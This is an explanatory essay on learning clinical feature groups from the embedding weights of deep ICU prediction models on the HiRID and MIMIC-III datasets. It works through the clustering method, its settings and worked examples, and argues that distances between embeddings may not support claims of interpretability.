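# Recovering Clinical Variable Groups from a Deep Model's Learned Weights, and What This Shows About Transparency

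## Intensive-care prediction models and the claim about variable groups

Intensive care units (ICUs) treat patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Bedside monitors continuously log heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, laboratories return blood values at longer intervals, and staff record drugs, fluids and ventilator settings. Researchers train machine-learning models on these records to predict which patients will deteriorate, so that doctors can act earlier. Many newer models are deep, meaning that they pass the input through several layers of learned numbers to produce a risk estimate. A doctor cannot tell from those numbers why the estimate is high or low.

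One attempt to make such models easier to understand starts from their input variables, or features, such as heart rate, lactate and the dose of a drug. In some deep models, each feature has its own small set of learned numbers. In *Data-Driven Discovery of Feature Groups in Clinical Time Series*, Sergeev, Burger and colleagues (2025), mostly at ETH Zurich, sorted the features of such a model into groups by comparing these numbers, and reported that the groups make clinical sense. Judging that claim requires knowing what goes into the model, what it predicts, and which part of it the groups come from.

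### Records, predictions and scores

A patient's stay enters the model as a time series, a table with one row per time step and one column per feature. Most cells of the raw table are empty. In 400 stays from a large American database, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *ICare-DT* that the heart-rate entry changed from one hour to the next 57% of the time, while the entry for creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, changed 4% of the time. The gaps are not random, because what staff measure and when depends on the hospital's habits and on how ill the patient is.

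A model needs a number in every cell, so researchers fill in missing values. In *On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series*, Kuznetsova, Pace and colleagues (2023) carried the last measured value forward. If there was no earlier value, they used the feature's average, which is zero after rescaling. Sergeev and colleagues followed the same protocol and used the same two public datasets.

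HiRID comes from a 60-bed unit at Bern University Hospital in Switzerland. According to PhysioNet, which distributes the dataset, it contains 681 variables from almost 34,000 admissions between 2008 and 2016, with one entry every two minutes. The benchmark version in the two ETH papers has 231 features, many of them drugs and other treatments, and a week of data takes up 2,016 time steps.

The benchmark version of MIMIC-III, an American dataset, has only 18 features, mostly vital signs and consciousness scores, while HiRID has 231. Its time steps are also twelve times as long as HiRID's. A person can look over 18 features at a glance but hardly 231, so the case for automatic grouping depends mainly on HiRID.

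The work on learned groups concerns three kinds of prediction:

- **Mortality**, on both datasets: a single estimate, made early in the stay, of whether the patient will die before it ends.
- **Circulatory failure**, on HiRID: a fresh estimate at every time step of whether the circulation will fail in the coming hours. Failure means arterial lactate above 2 mmol/l together with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. These conditions must hold for two thirds of the time points in a two-hour window.
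- **Decompensation**, on MIMIC-III: a fresh estimate at every time step of whether the patient will die within 24 hours.

Kuznetsova and colleagues give a 12-hour horizon for circulatory failure and a 48-hour observation period for MIMIC-III mortality, while Sergeev and colleagues give 8 and 24 hours. Both papers take their labels from the same published benchmarks, so they are probably describing the same data differently.

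Most patients survive and most hours pass without a crisis, so a model that never raised an alarm would be right nearly all the time. Both papers therefore give most weight to the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A risk estimate triggers an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of true events that the alarms caught. A lower threshold catches more events but usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall across all thresholds, and the area under it summarizes the curve as one number between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

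Chance level on this scale depends on how common the event is. Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, plot it as a line at the share of positive cases. If an event follows 5% of the time steps, random guessing scores about 0.05 and a model that scores 0.40 is doing well. The more familiar area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) tends to be close to its maximum on such data, which makes good and mediocre models harder to tell apart.

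Models built for one task at one hospital, like those in the two ETH papers, tend to lose accuracy elsewhere, as Jagd and colleagues confirmed on American data. Since 2025 several teams have turned to foundation models, which they train on large pooled records and then apply to many tasks. Jang (2025), in *PULSE-ICU*, adapted one such model to 18 prediction tasks. Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, trained theirs, ICareFM, on 650,000 stays from the United States, Europe and China, and applied it to hospitals and tasks absent from its training. In an August 2026 talk at CAIM (2026), a medical-AI centre in Vienna, Moritz Fuchs reported that an adapted ICareFM beat local models trained on more than 60,000 stays at one German hospital. Li and colleagues trained their November 2026 model on 140,473 stays, but gradient boosting, an older method that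 adds up many small decision trees, forecast better on the same data. They also consider it unproven that models can predict how an individual patient will respond to treatment. A few models have reached clinical trials, including the Korean cardiac-arrest predictor in *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026). However, *Blood biomarker trajectories in ICU-directed prediction models* (2026), a scoping review, still lists missing external validation among the obstacles to wider use.

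### One time step through the model

Kuznetsova and colleagues designed the architecture in 2023, and Sergeev and colleagues kept its structure. For example, a HiRID patient might have a high heart rate and high lactate at a single time step while receiving norepinephrine, a vasopressor. The model processes these values in four stages.

**Per-feature embedding.** The model turns each value into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. For a numerical feature $f$ with rescaled value $x_{t,f}$ at time $t$, the calculation is

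$$e_{t,f} = x_{t,f}\, w_f + b_f ,$$

where $w_f$ is the feature's weight vector and $b_f$ its bias vector. These two vectors are the feature's embedding weights. In the HiRID models that Kuznetsova and colleagues settled on, each has 64 entries, so 128 learned numbers belong to heart rate, another 128 to lactate, and so on. A categorical feature, such as the ventilator mode, has one weight vector for each category. A further nonlinear function then processes the results.

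When a patient has no lactate value yet, the gap-filling puts in a zero, so the first term of the formula is zero and the model receives only the bias vector $b_f$ for lactate. The same applies to other laboratory tests that staff rarely measure, which contribute only their bias vectors for much of the record.

**Group embedding.** A feature group is a set of features that the model processes together before combining them with the rest. A table of ones and zeros, with one row per feature and one column per group, specifies which features belong to each group. Each group has its own small network, such as a Transformer, which updates each vector it receives using the others. If heart rate and norepinephrine share a group and lactate is in another, the first group's network can relate heart rate and norepinephrine directly, while a different network processes lactate.

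At each time step, the model aggregates the outputs of all groups into one vector. It can concatenate them, average them, or take a weighted sum using weights it computes itself, which is called attention.

The last network, the sequence model, takes the vectors of successive time steps and produces the prediction. To predict circulatory failure, Kuznetsova and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit, which carries a running summary from step to step. They used a Transformer for the other tasks.

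Training adjusts all four stages at once. The error in the final prediction flows back through the sequence model and the groups to the embedding weights, and each round of training shifts those weights slightly to reduce the error. Heart rate therefore has different embedding weights in a mortality model than in a model of circulatory failure, but within one trained model the weights are the same for every patient and every hour. Sergeev and colleagues accordingly take the weights to describe a feature's role in a given task, and the groups they derive apply to the model as a whole rather than to a single patient.

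### Why group the features, and how experts do it

Without groups, the model could let all features interact at once. HiRID's 231 features would then form 26,565 possible pairs at every time step, most of them of no medical interest, compared with 153 pairs for the 18 features of MIMIC-III. Kuznetsova and colleagues suggest that grouping helps because related features interact more and noise from unrelated ones does less damage. Their results fit this explanation, since groups improved predictions on HiRID but made little or no improvement on MIMIC-III. They also chose groups because doctors already think in groups of measurements, and a model whose parts correspond to those groups makes it possible to examine which part mattered.

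They fixed these expert-defined groups before training, using the datasets' public documentation, and tested two main schemes. The organ-system scheme divides the HiRID features among seven systems: brain, heart and circulation, blood, immune system, liver, lungs and kidneys. An intensive-care physician checked the assignments. The measurement-type scheme sorts variables by source into laboratory values, monitor readings, bedside observations, treatments and quantities derived from other data.

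Both schemes are sensible, but they group the variables quite differently. Neither keeps together the features that define circulatory failure, the event the model has to predict. That definition combines lactate, arterial pressure and vasopressors. The organ-system scheme puts pressure and vasopressors under circulation but lactate under blood. The measurement-type scheme puts lactate under laboratory values, pressure under monitor readings and vasopressors under treatments.

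Kuznetsova and colleagues acknowledge that predefined groups make the model less flexible and require clinical knowledge to define, and that assigning each feature to only one group ignores that many features matter to more than one organ. Sergeev and colleagues add that with hundreds of variables, even medical experts struggle to define groups that are both meaningful and useful to the model. The same groups also may not suit every task.

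### What "clinically interpretable" could mean

Sergeev and colleagues' remedy is to learn the groups during training. As the model trains, a clustering algorithm repeatedly compares the features' embedding weights and groups features with similar weights. They released the work in November 2025 and published it in 2026 in the proceedings of the Machine Learning for Health symposium (ML4H). They report that the learned groups predict about as well as the expert-defined ones. They also call the groups "clinically interpretable" and say that this enables "data-driven discovery of task-relevant relationships between variables". To support this, they analysed the groups with a medical doctor and found them "generally clinically explainable", although some of the larger ones mixed heterogeneous variables.

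The accuracy claim is easy to define, but the interpretability claim could mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The claim could mean that the groups match medical categories, but Sergeev and colleagues do not say that they do. Such a match would be striking if the algorithm, without any medical knowledge, put the liver tests in one group and the ventilator settings in another. One could measure it by counting how often the learned and expert-defined groups agree on which features belong together. Sergeev and colleagues instead describe most of their learned groups as novel, and treat the distance from the expert schemes as a sign that the method has discovered something. That is a legitimate aim, but it means that agreement with medical categories can no longer serve as proof that the groups make sense.

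It could also mean that a clinician can look at a group and name it. Given heart rate, lactate and norepinephrine, many doctors would say "shock", the state in which the circulation no longer supplies the organs. This is closest to what the paper did. But nearly all the variables in an intensive-care record are connected through the patient's illness, and trained doctors are good at finding connections, so a plausible name may reflect the doctor's knowledge more than anything in the weights. The names would count as evidence only if doctors named learned groups more successfully than random ones and independently arrived at similar names.

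The most demanding meaning is that a clinician can learn from the groups what the model does. Of the three, only this is a transparency claim, meaning a claim that people can understand how a model works or why it gave an output. If the list puts heart rate, lactate and norepinephrine together, the model processes them together by construction, as it would if the groups had been chosen at random. But the list doesn't show what the group's network computes from these variables or how much the final prediction depends on the result. A group that every doctor would label "shock" might hardly affect the risk estimate, or might affect it through norepinephrine alone, as a sign that the staff were already worried. A group with no recognizable clinical theme could determine most of the predictions. Finding out how much a group matters requires changing or removing its input and measuring the effect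 on the output.

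## Turning embedding weights into groups during training

Sergeev and colleagues build the clustering into the model's ordinary training, so that the weights and the groups change in turn. The researcher chooses the number of groups, $K$, in advance and gives each group a starting centre $\mu_k$, a point in the same space as the weights. Each round of training then has five steps:

1. The model embeds the features of a small batch of patients, processes them in their current groups and makes its predictions.
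2. It computes the loss, which is the prediction error plus a penalty for features that lie far from the centre of their group.
3. Gradient descent shifts every learned number, including the embedding weights, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. The clustering algorithm assigns the features to groups again, using the new weights.
5. If any feature has changed group, the centres move towards their new members and the algorithm assigns the features once more.

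The method allows steps 4 and 5 to run only every so often, but Sergeev and colleagues ran them after every batch.

Gradient descent uses the prediction error to adjust the embedding weights, and features whose weights become similar are grouped together. It cannot adjust the groups directly because it relies on how the loss responds to a tiny change in a number, and a feature cannot move to another group by a tiny amount. Training does not include a test of whether moving lactate, for example, to a different group would improve the predictions.

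### Making the features comparable

To cluster the features, the algorithm needs a distance between any two of them, so each feature must have a vector of the same length. The embedding weights don't provide this. In the HiRID models, heart rate has 128 numbers, while a ventilator setting with five categories has 384 (five weight vectors and a bias vector). Sergeev and colleagues bring them to a common length with a unification function,

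$$u_f = U(W_f) = \big[\, b_f,\ \mathrm{Combine}(w_{f,1},\dots,w_{f,C_f}) \,\big],$$

where $W_f$ stands for all the embedding weights of feature $f$, $b_f$ is its bias vector and $C_f$ is its number of categories, which is 1 for a numerical feature. They tried four versions.

The simplest version drops the weight vectors and compares features by their biases alone. It must do this for numerical features too, or the vectors being compared would again differ in length. This avoids having to decide how to merge categories, and the bias matters because it is all the model receives from a laboratory test that nobody has ordered yet. But the bias does not reflect how the model weights a feature's value, so this version would treat two features with the same bias as identical even if high values of each shift the embedding in opposite directions.

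Another version keeps the weight vectors of numerical features and uses zero vectors for categorical features. This loses no information about the numerical features, but the categorical features then differ from each other only in their biases, so they look more alike than they are. They may also end up close to numerical features whose weights happen to be small.

The remaining versions sum or average a feature's category vectors, so that every category contributes. With either method, the length of the result can depend on the number of categories. If nine vectors of equal length point in unrelated directions, their sum is about three times as long as each one, which may be enough to place the feature far from all others. Their mean is only about a third as long as each one. Opposite categories can also cancel under both methods, so a feature whose categories strongly shift the embedding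 in opposite directions can have a combined vector near zero, like a feature with little effect.

### Assigning features to groups

Once each feature has its vector $u_f$, any standard clustering algorithm can group the features. Sergeev and colleagues tested three algorithms that represent each group by a centre.

K-means assigns each feature to the nearest centre and then moves each centre to the average of its members, repeating both operations until nothing changes. In the membership matrix $M$, the table of ones and zeros that specifies the groups, this gives

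$$M_{f,k} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ k = \arg\min_{l} \lVert u_f - \mu_l \rVert, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

K-means is fast and has few settings to tune. It works best when the groups are round and similar in width. It assigns each feature entirely to one group, even when the feature lies halfway between two centres.

Fuzzy K-means gives each feature a degree of membership in every group. In the standard formula, with $d_{f,k}$ for the distance between feature $f$ and centre $k$,

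$$p_f^k = \frac{d_{f,k}^{-2/(m-1)}}{\sum_l d_{f,l}^{-2/(m-1)}} .$$

A higher fuzziness $m$ spreads the memberships more evenly. If one of two centres is three times as far away as the other, the memberships are 0.9 and 0.1 at $m=2$, but about 0.63 and 0.37 at $m=5$. For mortality on HiRID, Sergeev and colleagues tried 2, 5 and 10 and got the best predictions with 5. At that value, the boundaries between groups are quite blurred.

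A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) also estimates how far each group spreads in each direction, so a group can be wide or elongated. A feature's score for a group is the probability that the feature came from that group. With 128-dimensional vectors, a full description of the spread takes 8,256 numbers per group, which are hard to estimate from HiRID's 231 features. Simpler descriptions need far fewer numbers, and Sergeev and colleagues tuned the choice of description along with the other settings.

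They considered only clustering algorithms that use centres, because slowing the centres' movement helps keep the groups stable. This excluded DBSCAN, for example, which builds groups from dense regions and doesn't require the number of groups in advance. They also chose not to move the centres by gradient descent, because they expected its randomness to make the groups less stable.

All three algorithms need starting centres, which can come from k-means++ or from the expert-defined groups. K-means++ picks one feature's vector at random as the first centre, then draws each further centre from the remaining features with a probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest existing centre. A feature at distance 4 is sixteen times as likely to become the next centre as a feature at distance 1, so the centres tend to start far apart. Sergeev and colleagues' appendix gives the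 *inverse* squared distance, which would place the centres close together, but this is probably a slip because the algorithm they cite does the opposite. The weights are still random at this point, so the initial k-means++ groups have no medical content. With the expert-defined groups, each centre is computed from the vectors of that group's members.

The number of groups can fall during training, because a group may lose all its members, but it cannot rise above $K$. Sergeev and colleagues chose $K$ and the other settings by prediction quality. They considered choosing the $K$ whose groups vary least across repeated clusterings of resampled data, but rejected this because their main goal was prediction. That criterion seems at least as relevant for someone who wants to interpret the groups.

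### Letting a feature belong to several groups

Hard groups give each feature only one place, although measurements of body fluid, to use Sergeev and colleagues' example, concern both the circulation and the kidneys. Their soft version therefore lets a feature into every group for which its score comes close to its best score:

$$M_{f,k} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \frac{p_f^k}{\max_l p_f^l} > \Delta, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

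Suppose a feature scores 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04 for three groups and the threshold $\Delta$ is 0.9. Dividing by the highest score gives 1, 0.92 and 0.08, so the feature joins the first two groups. As $\Delta$ approaches 1, each feature keeps only its highest-scoring group and the method becomes hard clustering.

Sergeev and colleagues chose this rule after simpler ones failed. A threshold on the raw scores needed a different value for each group and each training run. Admitting the top 5% of features to each group would have forced all groups to be the same size, about 12 features on HiRID. They also tried a softmax, which rescales the scores to add up to 1, but thresholds above roughly 0.4 left groups empty, while thresholds around 0.3 put every feature in every group. They suspect that the distances are too similar early in training for such a threshold to separate them.

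Dividing by the maximum ensures that every feature has a group, since its best score always becomes 1. Groups could still be empty, so the implementation first gives each group at least one feature. Even then, groups tended to end up with too many features.

Overlap also makes the groups harder to interpret, because membership in a group no longer distinguishes a feature from those outside it. This problem may not arise in practice. No feature appears twice in the groups that Sergeev and colleagues publish for their best soft model, a GMM for circulatory failure. This is likely because a GMM's probabilities fall very steeply with distance when the vectors have many dimensions, so one group gets nearly all the probability and no other comes near the threshold.

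### Keeping the groups stable

The weights change throughout training, so groups could keep breaking up before the rest of the model has adapted to them. A feature that changes group also enters a network that has never processed it. Sergeev and colleagues describe a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. If the groups settle earlier, the other parts of the model can train on them for longer, but the model tries fewer groupings. Two mechanisms control this trade-off.

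The first is the penalty in the loss, or regulariser. It divides the distances between features and their own centres by the distances between centres:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{f \in G_k} \lVert u_f - \mu_k \rVert}{\sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \lVert \mu_k - \mu_{k'} \rVert}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} .$$

Here $G_k$ is the set of features in group $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Sergeev and colleagues describe the numerator as tightening the groups and the denominator as pushing them apart. But they take the gradient only with respect to the embedding weights and treat the centres as fixed, so the denominator cannot push anything. Its only effect is to weaken the pull on the features when the centres are far apart. The pull on feature $f$ has the size

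$$\frac{\lambda}{\sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \lVert \mu_k - \mu_{k'} \rVert},$$

and it always points towards the feature's current centre. It is equally strong for a feature at the edge of a group and for one near the middle.

This makes the groups steadier, but the penalty also pulls together the weights of any features that share a group, including those grouped by chance. Tight, well-separated groups at the end of training are therefore partly a product of the penalty, and the larger $\lambda$ is, the less their tightness shows about the data.

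In a soft form of the penalty, every feature contributes to every group's term according to its membership in that group. The printed formula multiplies the feature's vector by the membership, rather than its distance from the group's centre. This would pull a feature with membership one half towards a point twice as far from the origin as the centre. Anyone reusing this form should check how the released code handles it.

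The other device slows the centres. When the clustering produces a new centre $\mu_k'$, the method mixes it with the old one:

$$\mu_k \leftarrow \alpha\, \mu_k + (1-\alpha)\, \mu_k' .$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, a centre keeps a quarter of its old position at each update, so only about 6% of the original position remains after two updates. With $\alpha = 0.95$, about 90% remains. A centre that moves slowly protects the groups from a single unusual batch, but it also lags behind its members, so a feature may stay in a group whose other members have moved away from it.

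For a GMM the spread $\Sigma_k$ needs updating as well:

$$\Sigma_k \leftarrow \alpha\, \Sigma_k + (1-\alpha)\, \Sigma_k' + \alpha(1-\alpha)(\mu_k-\mu_k')(\mu_k-\mu_k')^{\top} .$$

The last term widens the group in the direction its centre has just moved. Sergeev and colleagues considered two other ways of averaging Gaussian distributions and chose this one because it is the fastest to compute.

### One training step by hand

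This example follows one full round of K-means with two groups and four invented features, A to D. Each weight vector and each bias vector has a single entry, so $u_f$ has two coordinates, the bias and the weight. After earlier rounds, the centres are at $\mu_1 = (0, 0)$ and $\mu_2 = (4, 0)$, with A, B and C in group 1 and D in group 2.

A lies at (0, 1) and B at (0, −1). They have the same bias and opposite weights, so the bias-only version of the unification function could not distinguish them. Using both coordinates puts them 2 apart, but they are still in the same group.

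The model predicts with these groups and computes the loss. A, B and D are each 1 away from their centres and C is 1.8 away, so the distances add up to 4.8. The centres are 4 apart, and the denominator includes this distance twice, once for each centre, which makes 8. The penalty is therefore 4.8 / 8 = 0.6.

For the gradient step, let the learning rate be 1 and $\lambda$ be 0.8, which is large enough to make the pull visible. Each feature then moves 0.8 / 8 = 0.1 towards its centre. Suppose the prediction error also moves C by 0.7 to the right and D by 0.1 to the left, and leaves A and B where they are.

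| Feature | Before the step | Old group | After the step | Distance to $\mu_1$ | Distance to $\mu_2$ | New group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 4.1 | 1 |
| B | (0, −1) | 1 | (0, −0.9) | 0.9 | 4.1 | 1 |
| C | (1.8, 0) | 1 | (2.4, 0) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| D | (5, 0) | 2 | (4.8, 0) | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2 |

C is now closer to the second centre and changes group, so the centres are recalculated. The average of A and B is (0, 0), which leaves $\mu_1$ in place. The average of C and D is (3.6, 0). With $\alpha = 0.25$, the first coordinate of $\mu_2$ becomes 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 3.6 = 3.7. When the algorithm assigns the features again, no feature changes group, since C is 1.3 from $\mu_2$ and 2.4 from $\mu_1$. In the next round, the model processes C together with D, and the penalty now pulls C towards D's group instead of back towards A and B.

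The prediction error moved C out of group 1 because a different weight for C lowered the loss while C was still in that group. It becomes clear only after the move whether C is more useful grouped with D. If it isn't, C returns to group 1 only if later errors happen to move its weights back.

With fuzzy K-means and soft membership, C would have been a borderline case before the step, when its distances to the centres were 1.8 and 2.2. With a threshold of 0.9, C belongs to one group at $m=2$, where its second-best score is 67% of its best, and to both at $m=5$, where the figure is just over 90%.

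### Settings

Sergeev and colleagues suggest starting with three to five groups, a moving-average rate $\alpha$ of 0.25 and a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.0001. At that weight, the pull in the example would be 8,000 times weaker. They also suggest k-means++, bias-only vectors, attention to combine the groups' outputs, and the hard form of the penalty. They present these values only as a first attempt, because no single configuration was best across tasks. The settings behind their highest AUPRC differed for each of the five models they examined in detail:

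| Model | Starting centres | Categorical weights | Combining group outputs | Form of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRID circulatory failure, soft GMM | k-means++ | mean | mean | soft |
| HiRID mortality, K-means | k-means++ | bias only | attention | hard |
| HiRID mortality, fuzzy K-means | expert groups | sum | mean | hard |
| MIMIC-III decompensation, GMM | expert groups | mean | attention | soft |
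| MIMIC-III mortality, K-means | k-means++ | sum | mean | soft |

The suggested bias-only vectors were best for only one of the five models. The best numerical settings also varied between models. A penalty weight of 0.0001 was best for circulatory failure, but with fuzzy K-means on HiRID mortality it gave an AUPRC of 0.468, compared with 0.629 without the penalty. K-means on MIMIC-III mortality also did best without the penalty. For the two mortality models that use K-means, the best moving-average rates were 0.95 on HiRID and 0.25 on MIMIC-III.

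These comparisons are weaker than they look, because the other settings seem to have varied at the same time. For each model, every setting's table has the same top score, which suggests that each entry is the best run found with that value. A value may therefore have scored badly only because the search combined it with poor values of the other settings. The search could hardly have tried every combination, because the values in the tables allow 8,640 for the soft GMM alone, and its best runs took about five hours each.

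The clustering adds little to that time. For circulatory failure, the best runs averaged 348 minutes without groups, 403 with the organ-system groups and between 299 and 368 with most kinds of learned groups. Only soft fuzzy K-means took much longer, at 544 minutes.

Having to tune the number of groups matters more for interpretation than for prediction. With the soft GMM for circulatory failure, the best AUPRC was 0.393 with three groups, 0.403 with five, 0.396 with seven, 0.395 with nine and 0.389 with eleven. A hospital that only wants predictions could use any of these models. But a clinician would see three groups in one model and eleven in another, and a difference of about 0.01 in AUPRC is a weak reason to prefer one grouping as a description of how the variables are related.

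### Grouping features by other information

Earlier methods also used learned weights to group features. One is OSCAR, a regression method from 2008, which *Instance-wise Feature Grouping* (Masoomi, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used for comparison. OSCAR pushes the coefficients of related variables towards the same size, and variables with equal coefficients form a group. Equal coefficients have a clear meaning in a regression, because each coefficient is its variable's effect on the prediction. But an embedding weight in a deep model is only the start of a long calculation, so variables with similar weights may not have similar effects.

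Other methods compare the measurements instead. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *MedFACT*, group features that develop similarly over time in the same patients. A separate recurrent network condenses each feature's history in patient $n$ into a vector $z_i^{(n)}$, and the similarity of features $i$ and $j$ is an average over all $N$ patients:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i^{(n)} - z_j^{(n)} \rVert_1}{\sigma}\right),$$

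where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Spectral clustering then divides the features where the similarities between them are weakest. The networks learn from the outcome to be predicted, so the groups still depend on the task, but two features count as similar because of what happened to patients. This is easier to explain to a doctor than a distance between weights. On the other hand, features that reliably move in opposite directions, such as blood pressure and lactate in shock, may get dissimilar vectors although they are closely related.

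Ma and colleagues also keep the groups stable in a simpler way, by stopping regrouping after the first 20% of training. They propose setting the number of groups to the square root of the number of features, which balances the number of groups against their size. This gave four groups for 17 features of kidney patients and six for 34 intensive-care features, and the best predictions in both cases. For HiRID it would give about 15 groups, three times the upper limit of the range Sergeev and colleagues suggest. As the number of groups rose, existing groups split and few features moved between them, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to interpret the groups. Grouping raised the AUPRC from 0.782 to 0.805 for sepsis and from 0.748 to 0.765 for the 662 kidney patients, though the gain for kidney patients is well within the variation between test sets.

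A more recent method, from *Unsupervised Feature Selection Through Group Discovery* (Lifshitz, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2026), learns groups and selects the most informative ones without using any labels. These groups describe the structure of the data, so they would be the same for mortality and circulatory failure.

All these methods produce one set of groups for everybody. Masoomi and colleagues argue that this can be wrong, because different features may belong together in different people. Their network takes a patient's data and produces a membership matrix for that patient. The method adds up the features within each group and looks for groups whose sums preserve as much information as possible about both the original features and the outcome. Features share a group when they are redundant, meaning that none of them adds much once the group's sum is known. To train the membership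 matrix, they use Gumbel-softmax, which replaces each yes-or-no assignment with a nearly binary number that gradient descent can adjust. Training therefore adjusts the groups directly to reduce prediction error, which Sergeev and colleagues' method does not do.

One test of the method used the activity of 439 genes in patients from a study of chronic lung disease, and the task was to recognize smokers. The method selected different genes for smokers and non-smokers. The genes it chose most often for smokers were enriched for 20 known sets of immune-related genes, while those for non-smokers showed no such enrichment. A single list of groups would have hidden this difference. But if the groups can vary by patient, 400 patients may have 400 different groupings, and a clinician can no longer learn how the model is organized by checking one list.

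Explanations for individual patients can also be unstable. *Explanation Beyond Individual Features* (2025) addresses this problem in health records with a method called FlexGPC. Earlier work had used feature groups to make the selection of important features for each patient more stable, but this often reduced accuracy. FlexGPC learns both the groups and how to combine them, and it was more accurate and stable than the competing methods at predicting mortality and the diagnosis at the next admission.

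Imrie, Norcliffe and colleagues (2022), in *Composite Feature Selection Using Deep Ensembles*, start from a different idea of what a group is. They look for sets of features that predict the outcome together, such that removing any one member makes the set much less predictive. The model has the form

$$f(x) = \rho\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x_{G_i})\Big),$$

where $x_{G_i}$ contains the features in group $i$. Each group makes its own contribution, the model adds the contributions up, and a final function $\rho$ turns the total into a prediction. Several small networks each learn which features to let through, while penalties favour small and distinct groups. A feature may be in several groups or in none.

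The search is hard because even a single group drawn from 231 features can be formed in more than $10^{69}$ ways. Imrie and colleagues point out that overlapping groups are difficult to separate when one feature interacts independently with two others. They designed the method for static data, not for the time series in intensive-care records.

Clinicians are nevertheless likely to ask which features predict the outcome jointly. For example, a high lactate may be alarming mainly in patients who already receive norepinephrine. Composite feature selection aims to put these two features in one group, whereas Sergeev and colleagues' method does so only if training happens to give them similar weights.

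## Whether distances between weight vectors carry meaning

Clustering the embedding weights makes sense only if features with nearby weights play similar roles in the model. But the same model can often be written in other coordinates, which changes the distances between weights without changing its predictions.

### Stretching the embedding space

Suppose three features have the bias vectors A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 2). A is 2 away from C and 3 away from B, so K-means with two groups puts A with C. Multiplying the first coordinate of every embedding by 1/3 and the second by 3 leaves A in place but moves B to (1, 0) and C to (0, 6). A is now 1 away from B and 6 away from C, so K-means puts A with B.

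The next layer can undo this stretch. Suppose it multiplies each embedding by a matrix $V$. If $D$ is the stretch, replacing $V$ with $VD^{-1}$ gives the same result as before:

$$VD^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The original matrix maps C = (0, 2) to (2, 6), and the new matrix maps the stretched C = (0, 6) to the same point. If we stretch the weight vectors $w_f$ in the same way as the biases, the outputs match for every value of every feature. The model then makes the same predictions as before for every patient, so we can't use its accuracy to determine which grouping is right.

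### From recommender systems to deep networks

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that this problem arises in matrix factorization, a method that streaming services and shops use for recommendations. The data form a table $X$ with one row per user and one column per item. The model learns two matrices $P$ and $Q$ such that $XPQ^\top$ is close to $X$, and each row of $Q$ is the embedding of one item. People often judge the similarity of two items by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

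One common way to train such a model is to minimize

$$\lVert X - XPQ^\top \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert PQ^\top \rVert^2 .$$

The training objective here depends only on the product $PQ^\top$. For any invertible diagonal matrix $D$, the matrices $PD$ and $QD^{-1}$ have the same product, so they fit equally well, but the angles between items change. If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of $D$ makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. Three rescalings of one trained model gave very different similarities between items.

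Another common objective penalizes the two factors separately, with $\lambda(\lVert XP \rVert^2 + \lVert Q \rVert^2)$. Stretching one factor and shrinking the other now changes the penalty, so the solution is fixed except for rotations, which don't change angles or distances. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting similarities are the most meaningful ones. They expect similar or worse problems in deep models, but their proof covers only linear models.

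Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extended the argument to any point in a network that is followed by a linear layer. There, $D$ can be any invertible matrix, so it can also shear the space or stretch it along diagonal directions. Cain applied such transformations to a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and compensated for them in the next layer. The network classified every image as before, but only about eight of each image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. In a network for colour photographs, stretching one direction 20 times as much as another changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of the images. Cain chose these transformations, so the figures show how much distances could change, not how much they differ between ordinary training runs.

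The freedom is especially large when there are few features. In the MIMIC-III mortality model, each of the 18 features has a bias vector with 64 entries. Unless one of these vectors is a linear combination of the others, an invertible matrix can move them to almost any 18 positions, and so produce any grouping. HiRID's 231 vectors cannot all move independently, but 64 of them still could, and their new positions would determine the rest.

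*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replied to Steck and colleagues that the training objective is at fault. Keeping every embedding at length 1 during training rules out most stretches, because they would change the lengths. Normalizing the embeddings after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already altered the angles.

The proof has a gap, however. For a diagonal stretch to keep every embedding $q_j$ at length 1, it must satisfy

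$$\sum_i \left(d_i^{-2} - 1\right) q_{j,i}^2 = 0 \quad \text{for every } j .$$

Bouhsine concludes that every term must be zero, but positive and negative terms can also cancel. The result holds when there are enough embeddings in general position, meaning with no special alignment. Eighteen vectors with 64 entries are too few, because they give only 18 equations for 64 unknowns. HiRID's 231 vectors would normally rule out diagonal stretches, but not the more general matrices that Cain considers, which have 2,080 unknowns even when rotations are ignored.

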